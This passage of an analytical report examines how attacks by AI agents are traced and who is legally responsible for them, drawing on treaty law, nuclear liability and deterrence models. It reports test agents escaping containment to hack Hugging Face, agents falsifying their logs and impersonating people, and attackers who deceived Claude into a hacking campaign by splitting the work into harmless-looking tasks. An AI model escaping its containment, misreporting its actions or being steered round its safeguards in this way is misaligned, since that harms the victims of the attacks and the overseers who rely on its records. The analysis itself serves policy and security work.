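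| | Stolen account | Open-weight model | False flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | The trail may end at a computer whose owner is another victim | The attacker can run the model on private or hijacked computers | The attacker sends the traffic through a country that others already suspect |
| Which model? | Little effect if the model's provider keeps records | No provider has a record of the session | The attacker chooses a model that people associate with a rival |
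| Which principal? | The account holder looks guilty | There is no customer to look up | The agent copies another group's tools and language |
| Was it ordered? | The provider may still have the instructions, though they can contain lies | Only the attacker has the instructions and can delete them | Forged records make an order look like an accident, or an accident like an order |

The answers don't always come in this order. Hugging Face could follow its intruder's actions before it knew which model was taking them.

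Identifying the model used in an attack is much less useful for finding the attacker than identifying the sarin was at Ltamenah. That sarin pointed to Syria because, as far as anyone knew, nobody else made it that way. Anyone with enough chips to run a Chinese open-weight model could use it in an attack, though officials in a hurry might take its use as a sign of Chinese involvement. A model available only through its developer's own service is better evidence, because the developer can search its records for the attacker's session.

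Agents also make it harder to identify the principal from its habits. Investigators have often learned about human hackers from their working hours, spelling mistakes and reused tools. An agent can work through the night and write fluently in many languages, and its own habits, such as a preference for certain commands, come largely from the model. A criminal in one country and an intelligence service in another would leave similar traces if they used the same model, so a match between two attacks might be weak evidence that they had the same principal.

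People who work on national security have begun to worry that AI makes attacks harder to trace. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which no one could expect to get away with using, with AI-enabled attacks that are very hard to trace. It adds that AI-generated disinformation could obscure who was responsible. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) argues that retaliation on mere suspicion becomes more likely because cyber operations are opaque and fast. These are informed warnings, since neither paper measures how much harder attribution becomes.

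Generous and colleagues treat attribution and "rogue AI" as separate problems. They imagine a hidden human attacker when they discuss attribution and a system outside anybody's control when they discuss rogue AI. The July intrusions suggest that the two can be hard to tell apart, because the damage may not show whether a state is hiding its role or has lost control of its own software.

### When an order and an accident look the same

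A small calculation shows how much the possibility of an accident matters. Suppose that an attack shuts down a country's banks, and that officials suspect a particular state. Before examining the evidence, they put the probability that this state ordered the attack at 0.70 and the probability that someone else did it at 0.30. Investigators then find servers and code that the state has used before. The officials judge that they would see this evidence with probability 0.9 if the state was responsible, but only 0.1 if someone else was, since a third party would have had to copy the state's methods. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the state ordered it:

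(0.70 × 0.9) / (0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the state uses AI agents for hacking, and officials accept that one might have attacked the banks without an order. They have to divide their starting probabilities among three explanations. The servers and code would look the same whether or not anyone gave the order, so this evidence has a probability of 0.9 in both cases.

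| Explanation | Probability before the evidence | Probability of the evidence if true | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state ordered the attack | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| The state's agent attacked without an order | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Someone else did it | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The probability that the state ordered the attack has fallen from about 95 percent to 61 percent, although the forensic work is just as good. Officials can be about 97 percent sure that the attack came from the state's own people or software but far from sure that anyone there wanted it.

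More evidence of the same kind would barely help. Investigators could match ten more servers to the state, but each match would be as likely after an accident as after an order, so the odds of an order over an accident would stay at 5 to 3. Even if they ruled out every other suspect, the probability of an order couldn't rise above 0.625.

Investigators need evidence that would look different if the state had ordered the attack than if it had not. Suppose the state moved its own money out of the banks the day before, and that this had a probability of 0.6 under an order and 0.1 under either of the other explanations. Discovering it would raise the probability of an order to 0.90. Intercepted conversations, a sudden alert at the state's embassies or an attempt to shut the agent down could be similarly informative. Lieber and Press credit this kind of intelligence for most successful attributions,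 and it may matter more for agents than it did for bombs.

All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability of an accident. If officials begin with 0.70 for an order, 0.05 for an accident and 0.25 for someone else, they end at 0.90 for an order. The chance of an accident would be close to zero for a sarin bomb dropped from a jet, but nobody knows what it is for a state's hacking agents. The incidents of July 2026 show only that it isn't zero, and they involved test agents without their usual safeguards. The chance might be much lower for a state that contained its agents well, but outsiders would find it hard to check how well they were contained.

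A reader of Lieber and Press's 2013 article raised a human version of this problem, suggesting that Iran or Pakistan might pass a bomb to terrorists and then blame a small, expendable part of its own security forces. In reply, Press imagined an adviser proposing this plan to Iran's supreme leader. The adviser accepts that Israel and the United States will trace the bomb to Iran, but expects them to show mercy when Iran says that a rogue commander stole it. Press predicted that the leader would have the adviser hanged. He argued that no sane ruler would stake his life and country on his enemies believing such a story.

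His reply is convincing because states guard their nuclear weapons so closely that almost nobody would believe a commander had stolen one. "Our agent did it by itself" is easier to believe, now that two leading AI companies have had to say something similar and were telling the truth. That makes the excuse more useful to a state that is lying, but a truthful state may also struggle to be believed because its rivals will know how convenient the excuse is. How a government should act on a finding as uncertain as 0.61 is a question for deterrence theory.

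### What agents leave behind

Agents may also make intentions easier to prove. A human conspirator can keep a plan in his head, but the agent loop described earlier needs the goal, the instructions, every command and every result in writing, and many models also write out their reasoning. If investigators obtain the full record, they can read what the principal asked for. Greenblatt and his fellow reviewers could show that OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn about a scoring program, and that the instructions had told them to do something else. The OPCW has had no comparable record of what Syrian officers said to their pilots.

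Investigators can also repeat an agent's decision, as Anthropic did in its reruns. They can change one line of the agent's instructions to see whether it would still attack, which no court can do with a human officer.

The record has weaknesses as evidence, however. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their entries, and a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it believes. Written instructions are better evidence because they come from the principal rather than the model. But the principal may be lying to the model, and a state that runs its own model could forge the whole record. In all the 2026 cases, the organization that ran the agents wanted to know what had happened and published it, whereas a hostile state would probably do neither.

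A company that provides a model to outsiders may be able to see what a hostile state is doing with it. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping the operation while it closed accounts and notified victims. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

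According to Anthropic, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defenses. They also split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time, as a careful recruiter would with paid contractors. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down.

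Anthropic could answer two of the four questions directly. It knew that the model was Claude, and it could see that people had chosen the targets. The prompts deceived Claude, but they didn't hide this from Anthropic. Identifying the principal was harder, and security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published technical details that would let them check its conclusion about China. The case is therefore stronger evidence that providers can detect misuse than that any particular attribution is correct. Attackers have presumably learned from it to use open-weight models when they can. Those models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so for now attackers who choose them have to work with less capable models.

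Governments can still name a culprit quickly when the loss is large. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and The Record reported in November that the FBI had blamed North Korea. A theft of this size attracts a lot of investigators' attention, as Rid and Buchanan would expect. It is an easy case for the fourth question because the motive for stealing billions is obvious. The motive would be much less obvious if an agent broke into an exchange while trying to do something else.

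### Identifiers for agents

Investigators could more easily find out whose agent they are dealing with if agents had to carry identification. Alan Chan and colleagues have developed this idea in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) works out the identifiers in more detail, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company.

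Each identifier would belong to one running copy of a system, such as a single session, rather than to the model in general. Suppose an agent emails a courier company to order a delivery. The company could look up the identifier in the email to see which system sent it, who operates that system and perhaps whether it has caused trouble before. If the delivery turns out to be part of an attack, police can take the identifier to the provider and ask for the records of that session. Chan and colleagues point out that without identifiers, investigators may not know whom to investigate, and victims may not know whom to call to shut down a malfunctioning system. They think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that could greatly affect the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

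The scheme works best for people who have nothing to hide. A developer can cryptographically sign an identifier so that others can't forge it, but a thief who takes over an account gets a genuine identifier tied to the victim. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out. Websites could turn away any agent without one, but they would first have to recognize it as an agent, and Claude Mythos 5 pretended to be several people when it dealt with the maintainer on GitHub. Stricter checks on everyone would catch more of these agents, but they would also make ordinary people prove who they are. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the risks to privacy and of giving more power to the companies that would run such a system.

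Identifiers would help more in tracing accidents, where the developer has every reason to cooperate. If each of OpenAI's test agents had carried one, Hugging Face might have known within minutes whom to call. But an agent may try to remove an identifier that gets in the way of its task, so the developer would have to attach it somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through as it leaves the company. OpenAI's agents got past barriers of that kind in July 2026.

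## Who answers in law when nobody ordered the harm

Suppose investigators trace an attack to an AI agent and establish that nobody at the company running it wanted the attack to happen. The victims will still want compensation. Legal responsibility for a chemical or nuclear attack is fairly simple to assign, because armies hold most of these weapons and a state is responsible for whatever its army does. But private companies run most AI agents, and states are responsible for what private companies do only in special circumstances.

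### When an act counts as a state's

The rules come from a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts often rely on the articles, although they aren't a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers call the first condition "attribution", a word also used for tracing an attack. Here it means deciding whether a state must answer for a culprit who has already been identified.

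In a hypothetical case, a private security firm in country A uses an AI agent to track criminal hackers. The agent follows one of them to a server in country B and disables the server, which belongs to a hospital. The hospital loses its patient records and closes its emergency room for a week. Nobody told the agent to disable anything, and A's government had no part in the operation. None of the rules makes A responsible here, but small changes to the facts would.

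| Rule | What the state answers for | What would make A responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Its own organs, such as the army or a ministry | A's army runs the agent |
| Article 5 | Bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A law authorizes the firm to police computer networks for the state |
| Article 8, instructions | People who act on its instructions | An official tells the firm to disable the server |
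| Article 8, "effective control" | People whose particular operation it controls | Officials direct the operation against the server |
| Article 8, "overall control" | Organized groups whose operations it helps to plan and supervise | Officials help run the firm's campaign in general |
| Article 11 | Conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own | A's government embraces the attack |

If the army runs the agent, A can't escape responsibility by showing that the agent ignored orders. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or contravene instructions. The commission had soldiers and officials in mind, but it is hard to see why an army should be less responsible for its software. Saying that the agent acted on its own may therefore calm a crisis, but it may not help A much in court.

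A could also invoke Article 23, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to meet an obligation. But a state loses this excuse if it helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. After the intrusions of 2026, a state that lets an agent hack on its behalf would struggle to argue that it had not assumed this risk. B would still have to show that A had breached an obligation, and some obligations are hard to breach by accident. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs, for example, concerns coercion, and A was not trying to coerce anyone.

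Article 8 is the most contested rule. Suppose A's intelligence service pays the firm and gives it a list of hackers to watch. The service's instructions didn't include the hospital, so B would have to prove that the firm acted under A's control, and courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for financing and arming the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but not for everything the contras did. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It accepted "overall control," which requires the state to do more than provide money and equipment, but not to direct each operation.

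The International Law Commission plays down the conflict because the tribunal was dealing with individual guilt and deciding whether the rules for international wars applied, whereas the 1986 case was about a state's responsibility. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. B should therefore expect to face the harder test.

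Under the effective control test, an officer who picks the server and the method makes the state responsible, while one who sets a goal and leaves the rest to the software may not. States have long used militias to exploit this loophole, and agents make it cheaper to do so. A lawyer for B could reply that anyone running an agent has far more control than the patron of a militia, because they can read its instructions and switch it off. This is a good argument for holding the firm responsible for its agent, but a weaker one for holding the state responsible for the firm, which it controls only through a contract.

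Article 8 also covers "a person or group of persons," and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the firm as the person and the agent as its equipment, but that doesn't work if nobody can find out who operated the agent.

The remaining basis for holding a state responsible is Article 11, which covers conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the International Court of Justice treated it as Iran's own act from then on. A government is unlikely to endorse an attack in which software from its country has closed a hospital. It can express regret, and even help repair the damage, without adopting the attack.

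### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

If B can't show that the attack was A's act, it can argue that A should have prevented it. The classic case began in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because it concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had not warned the ships. The court ruled that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

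This duty, known as due diligence, suits AI agents in one respect, because it applies no matter who ordered the harm, or whether anyone did. However, a state breaches it only by "knowingly" allowing the harm. If B warns A that an agent is attacking the hospital and A does nothing, B has a strong case, but an agent can do its damage before anyone in government knows about it. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and American officials could hardly have known sooner.

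The court made proof easier for victims by letting them rely on circumstantial evidence, since a state usually controls the evidence on its own territory. But it refused to presume that a state knows about everything that happens there. A government that never inspects its AI companies might therefore benefit from its ignorance, unless courts hold that it had a duty to find out.

B could argue that A had such a duty and should have required companies to isolate dangerous agents from the internet. The duty would require A to take reasonable measures, but not to guarantee that they worked. Nobody knows what measures a court would consider reasonable for AI. Governments also disagree on whether due diligence is a binding duty for computer operations. France and the Netherlands have said that it is, while Israel has expressed doubt.

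### Regimes that need no intent

Chemical and nuclear weapons policy relies heavily on intent, but the law on nuclear power plants mostly does not. A reactor accident can injure people in several countries without anyone intending it. The victims would struggle to prove which of the plant's operator, its builder or a supplier of parts was at fault.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 deal with this in the same way. The operator of the plant is strictly liable, so victims have to prove that the accident harmed them, but not that anybody was careless. Liability is "channelled" to the operator, so victims can sue only the operator, even if the builder or a supplier was at fault. In return, the conventions allow countries to cap what the operator pays. The operator must carry insurance, and the courts of only one country generally hear the claims. Under the amended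 Paris Convention, in force since 2022, the operator's liability must be at least €700 million.

The United States reached a similar result with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Suppliers can still be liable under American law, but the operator's coverage pays on their behalf. Each large reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any damage beyond that. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

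Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. This includes private launches. For damage in space, such as a collision between satellites, the victim has to prove fault, presumably because both sides chose to take part in a dangerous activity.

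In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and cleanup and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet government paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Payment was slow and partial, but Canada did not have to show that any Soviet official had been careless, let alone hostile.

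A similar treaty for AI agents would close most of the legal gaps in the hospital case. B could claim compensation from A without proving an order, control or knowledge. Because A would have to pay for its companies' accidents, it would also have a reason to license and inspect those companies, as governments now do with private rocket launches.

Under such a treaty, strict liability would remove the need to prove that somebody ordered an attack, but victims would still have to find out whose agent it was. Satellites are easier to trace, because few countries launch them and other states can watch the launches. The Soviet Union never denied owning Cosmos 954. The nuclear conventions also exempt the operator from paying for accidents that result directly from war or insurrection. That exemption works only if everyone can tell an accident from an attack. A state that had deliberately used an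 agent to close the hospital might willingly call the closure an accident and pay the capped amount.

### Strict liability for AI developers

Several writers want to apply the same principle to AI companies through domestic law. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already imposes strict liability for such activities, which include blasting with dynamite. Cristian Trout's proposal from the same year is closer to nuclear liability law. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic events, up to a limit, and would have to insure against that liability.

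Strict liability is attractive mainly because courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field where best practice changes every few months. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to prove that the firm or the developer failed to take a precaution that a sensible company would have taken. Both companies could call experts to say that nobody had foreseen the agent's behavior, which would be no defense under strict liability. The developer would also have to decide whether a risky system was worth running at all, not only whether it had followed the usual procedures.

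Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

but a developer worth $500 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only

0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The developer therefore has no financial reason to spend $2 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would spare society $10 billion in expected harm. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If such a warning accident has a 10 percent chance of occurring and reaching court, an award of $100 billion would raise the developer's expected liability to the full $10 billion. But a judge could only guess at the probabilities of the larger disaster and the warning accident, and $100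 billion would be a very large award for a break-in at a few databases.

Critics object that strict liability would make AI more expensive and drive out small developers. Much of the benefit of a useful model goes to its users and their customers, so a developer that had to pay for every harm might hold back a model that did more good than damage. This objection is serious for everyday errors but weaker for attacks on outsiders such as the hospital, who got nothing from the agent and would otherwise bear the losses. Limiting strict liability to severe harm to third parties would avoid much of the problem.

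Insurance is harder because insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been few for AI agents. Thousands of companies also use the same model, so the same flaw might cause losses at many of them on the same day. Nuclear insurers had almost no loss history in 1957 either. They formed a pool that offered $60 million of cover, and the American government promised up to $500 million more. Governments could do something similar for AI, but this would subsidize the industry, and the bill could be large. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the plant's owner could pay only with the help of the Japanese state.

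Strict liability of the kind nuclear operators face fits open-weight models worst. A nuclear operator is licensed and runs a fenced site at a known address, while the developer of an open-weight model can't see who runs it, can't correct a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded, and often earns nothing from them. If the developer were strictly liable for every copy, it would probably stop releasing its models or move to a country without such a rule. Many of the best open-weight models already come from China, where a foreign hospital might find it hard to collect damages. If the law instead held whoever ran the copy liable, criminals would escape paying and the rule would reach only responsible companies. Liability alone probably can't solve the problem.

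Europe has chosen a narrower form of liability without fault. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Under the directive, victims must show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

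A maker can argue in its defense under the directive that the product left its control against the maker's will. This defense made more sense for a stolen drill than for software that can leave on its own. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), doubts that "I didn't want this to happen" should be a sufficient defense for an AI company, and suggests that regulators might instead examine what the company did to prevent the harm.

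### Whom people hold responsible

Even under strict liability, a victim must show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. In Hart and Honoré's view, courts rely on common sense about causes, which raises the question of how ordinary people judge causation when an AI agent is involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on this question with British and American volunteers.

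In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses and deserved blame. They also rated how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely it would have been without them. In a first study with 50 people, the AI scored 80 for causing the losses, and the user scored 42.

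The second study had about 160 participants and varied who had made the decisions. The table gives the average scores.

| What the user and the AI decided | User: cause / blame | AI: cause / blame |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both the goal and the hacking | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 |
| The AI chose both | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 |

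Letting the software choose the means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The middle row is closest to the hospital case and to the intrusions of 2026.

People didn't simply blame whoever acted last. In a third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. When the AI asked only for money and the human decided to hack the banks, participants rated the human about 92 for causing the losses and the AI less than 30. They also rated the human higher than the AI when the AI had ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction.

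A fourth study added the developer, which had either ignored the results of its security tests or failed to run them. When the AI had chosen to hack the banks, participants considered the developer about as much a cause as the AI. The user's ratings were lower than in the earlier study, but the AI's hardly changed. In a fifth study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, the user's causal score fell from 51 to 25.

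Carro and Lagnado take the fourth study as evidence against a "responsibility gap," the fear that nobody will answer for what an autonomous system does. The result is partly reassuring, because juries may well accept that an agent caused the harm and still hold the developer responsible. But the developer was careless in both versions of the story, so the study can't show whether people would also blame a careful one, as strict liability would require. The fifth result should worry anyone suing a user, because a defense lawyer might reduce the user's share of the blame just by describing the software in more detail.

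The volunteers reacted to short fictional stories, and the last two comparisons are between separate groups. Real jurors would hear evidence and receive instructions from a judge.

### The European Union's first test

The European Union can enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models without waiting for a victim to sue. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had this power since August 2, 2026. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

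*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This isn't strict liability, because the Commission has to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. But that finding concerns the company's own duties under the Act, so the Commission can fine it even if nobody ordered an attack.

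The agents' intrusions are the Commission's first test. Its officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31 (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Among other things, the office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

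As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU.

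The companies' best defense may be that the Act doesn't apply to research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) distinguishes two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

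Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly because a model that a company also uses to build products has more than one purpose. He compares the exemption with the EU's regulation of chemicals, which treats scientific research more leniently than research aimed at products. Work with a chemical counts as scientific only if it involves less than one tonne a year and takes place under controlled conditions. By that standard, a test whose agents reach the public internet is hard to call scientific research. But Pistillo admits that the comparison may not hold, because some science is done on a very large scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU privacy law defines scientific research much more broadly.

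Article 2(8) looks more promising for the companies, because an exercise to find out how well a new model can hack is plainly testing. Much may depend on whether the model was already in service. Pistillo argues that a company can put a model into service by letting its own staff use it, but the Act's definition refers to use "in the Union," and a lab in California could rely on those words. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply to models a company never releases. She notes that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

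Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The intrusions reached the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which seems to mean something a company does on purpose. A court would have to decide whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the software gets out of the laboratory.

The Commission's broader argument to Soares is that providers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, the fault lies in poor risk assessment, even if the failure appeared during a test. This argument is persuasive for a model that the company goes on to sell, but weaker for one that never leaves the company. Gori told Soares that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model still being tested. The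 Office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that would have little effect on a model that was never on that market.

The Commission could fine either company without winning this argument if it found the company's answers incomplete or misleading. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own." That power may prove useful because, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes, in both cases the company that caused the harm also held the main evidence and examined it only after something else prompted it to look.

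## Deterrence by threat of punishment

Fines and compensation deal with an attack after it has happened. To prevent attacks by other states, governments have mostly relied on the threat of retaliation. A threat deters an attack when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of punishment, *C* is what the punishment would cost the attacker, and *G* is what the attacker would gain. Suppose a state could gain $2 billion by shutting down a rival's banks, and retaliation would cost it $5 billion. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 40 percent. A nuclear counterstrike would cost so much that even a small chance of one may be enough. Few cyberattacks would justify one, so deterring them depends much more on *p*.

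That probability depends on the victim, who has to decide whether to punish a suspect that may be innocent. Let *V* be the value to the victim of punishing the right party, for instance by stopping an ongoing attack or warning off others. Let *W* be the cost of punishing the wrong one, which might include starting a war. If the victim's confidence in the culprit is *q*, punishment brings an average gain of *qV* and an average loss of (1 − *q*)*W*, so it makes sense only if

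*q* > *W* / (*V* + *W*)

If a mistake is three times as bad as a correct punishment is good, then *W* = 3*V* and the threshold is 0.75.

In the earlier example of an attack on a country's banks, officials who ignored the possibility of an accident were 95 percent confident that the suspected state had ordered it, which is enough to retaliate. Once they allowed for an accident, their confidence fell to 61 percent. That is too low to retaliate, and linking more servers to the state would not raise it enough.

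### Passing off an order as an accident

A state that understands the victim's threshold can exploit it by ordering the attack, making little effort to hide its servers, and announcing that its software malfunctioned. If the victim's confidence stays at 61 percent, the state gets the $2 billion with almost no risk of retaliation. It may not even need to order the attack explicitly. It could tell an agent to put pressure on the rival's economy, leave the agent connected to the internet, and avoid asking what it plans to do.

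The excuse that an attack was an accident loses credibility if states use it too often. Retaliation makes sense once more than three-quarters of the attacks that investigators trace to a state's own software were ordered, or more than three for every genuine accident. A state could therefore pass off up to three ordered attacks as accidents for each genuine one. A state whose agents never malfunction can't do this, which gives it a perverse reason not to contain them too well. The victim can only estimate how many of the attacks were accidents, and much of its information comes from what the state that owns the software admits.

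### Deterrence with several suspects

Victims often have more than one suspect. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers through machines in Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case, known as Solar Sunrise, to introduce a four-step model with several possible attackers and one defender.

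1. Chance gives at most one of the attackers an opportunity. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain.
2. The attacker decides whether to attack.
3. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it can learn about the incident, such as which servers were involved and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened.
4. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

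A defender can misread the signal in three ways. It may raise a false alarm, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian intrusion that was really a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. It may miss an attack, as Iran did when it attributed the damage from Stuxnet to faulty parts or incompetent engineers. Or it may blame the wrong party, as in Solar Sunrise.

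The defender in the model uses the same kind of threshold as before. The attacker's calculation changes slightly, because a defender that makes mistakes sometimes punishes the innocent. The attacker therefore considers how much attacking would raise its chance of punishment. A state that expects to be blamed even if it does nothing has less reason not to attack.

The model's main finding is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose states A and B have each attacked ten times, and a piece of code turns up in 80 percent of A's attacks and 20 percent of B's. Of the ten attacks with this code, eight are A's, so a victim that finds it can be 80 percent confident that A is guilty and will retaliate. Now suppose B doubles its attacks to twenty, four of which contain the code. A's share of the attacks with the code falls to eight out of twelve, or 67 percent, and the victim no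 longer retaliates. A has done nothing differently, but it can now attack more safely and will probably do so more often.

Attackers seem to understand this. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier hacking. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky) therefore warns the United States that concentrating on China and Russia would tempt other adversaries to be more aggressive.

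This effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubles its attacks, each is as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues also show that a defender can make itself less safe by detecting more attacks. In their invented example, Iran is the defender and retaliates against a country when it is at least 75 percent confident that the country attacked it. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities, and Saudi Arabia attacks at half of its own. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Every Israeli attack it detects looks Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects.

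An attack that looks Israeli therefore has about a 76 percent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. The threat of retaliation deters both countries when they have little to gain.

Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Most attacks that look Saudi are now Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, and Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt drops to about 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. In the end both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran's sensors have improved.

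Clearer evidence can also make attacks more likely. If American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, they may begin to doubt that North Korea is behind any attack that lacks it. In the paper's example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25 to 33 percent. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, as does detecting more attacks without making the culprit harder to identify. With AI agents, the risk is that governments will get better at noticing attacks by software but not at telling whether anyone ordered them.

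### An extension: attacks that no threat can reach

In the model, some attackers may gain so much that no threat deters them, but every attack is somebody's choice. The extension below, which is not in the paper, adds attacks that AI agents launch without anyone ordering them to. The victim's threats do not change the rate of these attacks.

Suppose that states A and B again carry out ten attacks each, and that A's agents also carry out five without an order, four of which contain the telltale code. A's orders now account for eight of the fourteen attacks with this code, so a victim that finds it can be only 57 percent confident that A gave an order. A again escapes retaliation, but this time because attacks by its own software leave the victim unsure.

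When B provided the cover, it became more suspect and faced more retaliation, which gave it a reason to hold back. But retaliation does not reduce the number of attacks that no one ordered. In this example, A and B could each carry out six times as many attacks before the victim's confidence returned to 75 percent (48 out of 64). If A's agents had caused one accident instead of five, A and B could have increased their attacks by only a fifth. Keeping agents under control therefore also helps to deter deliberate attacks.

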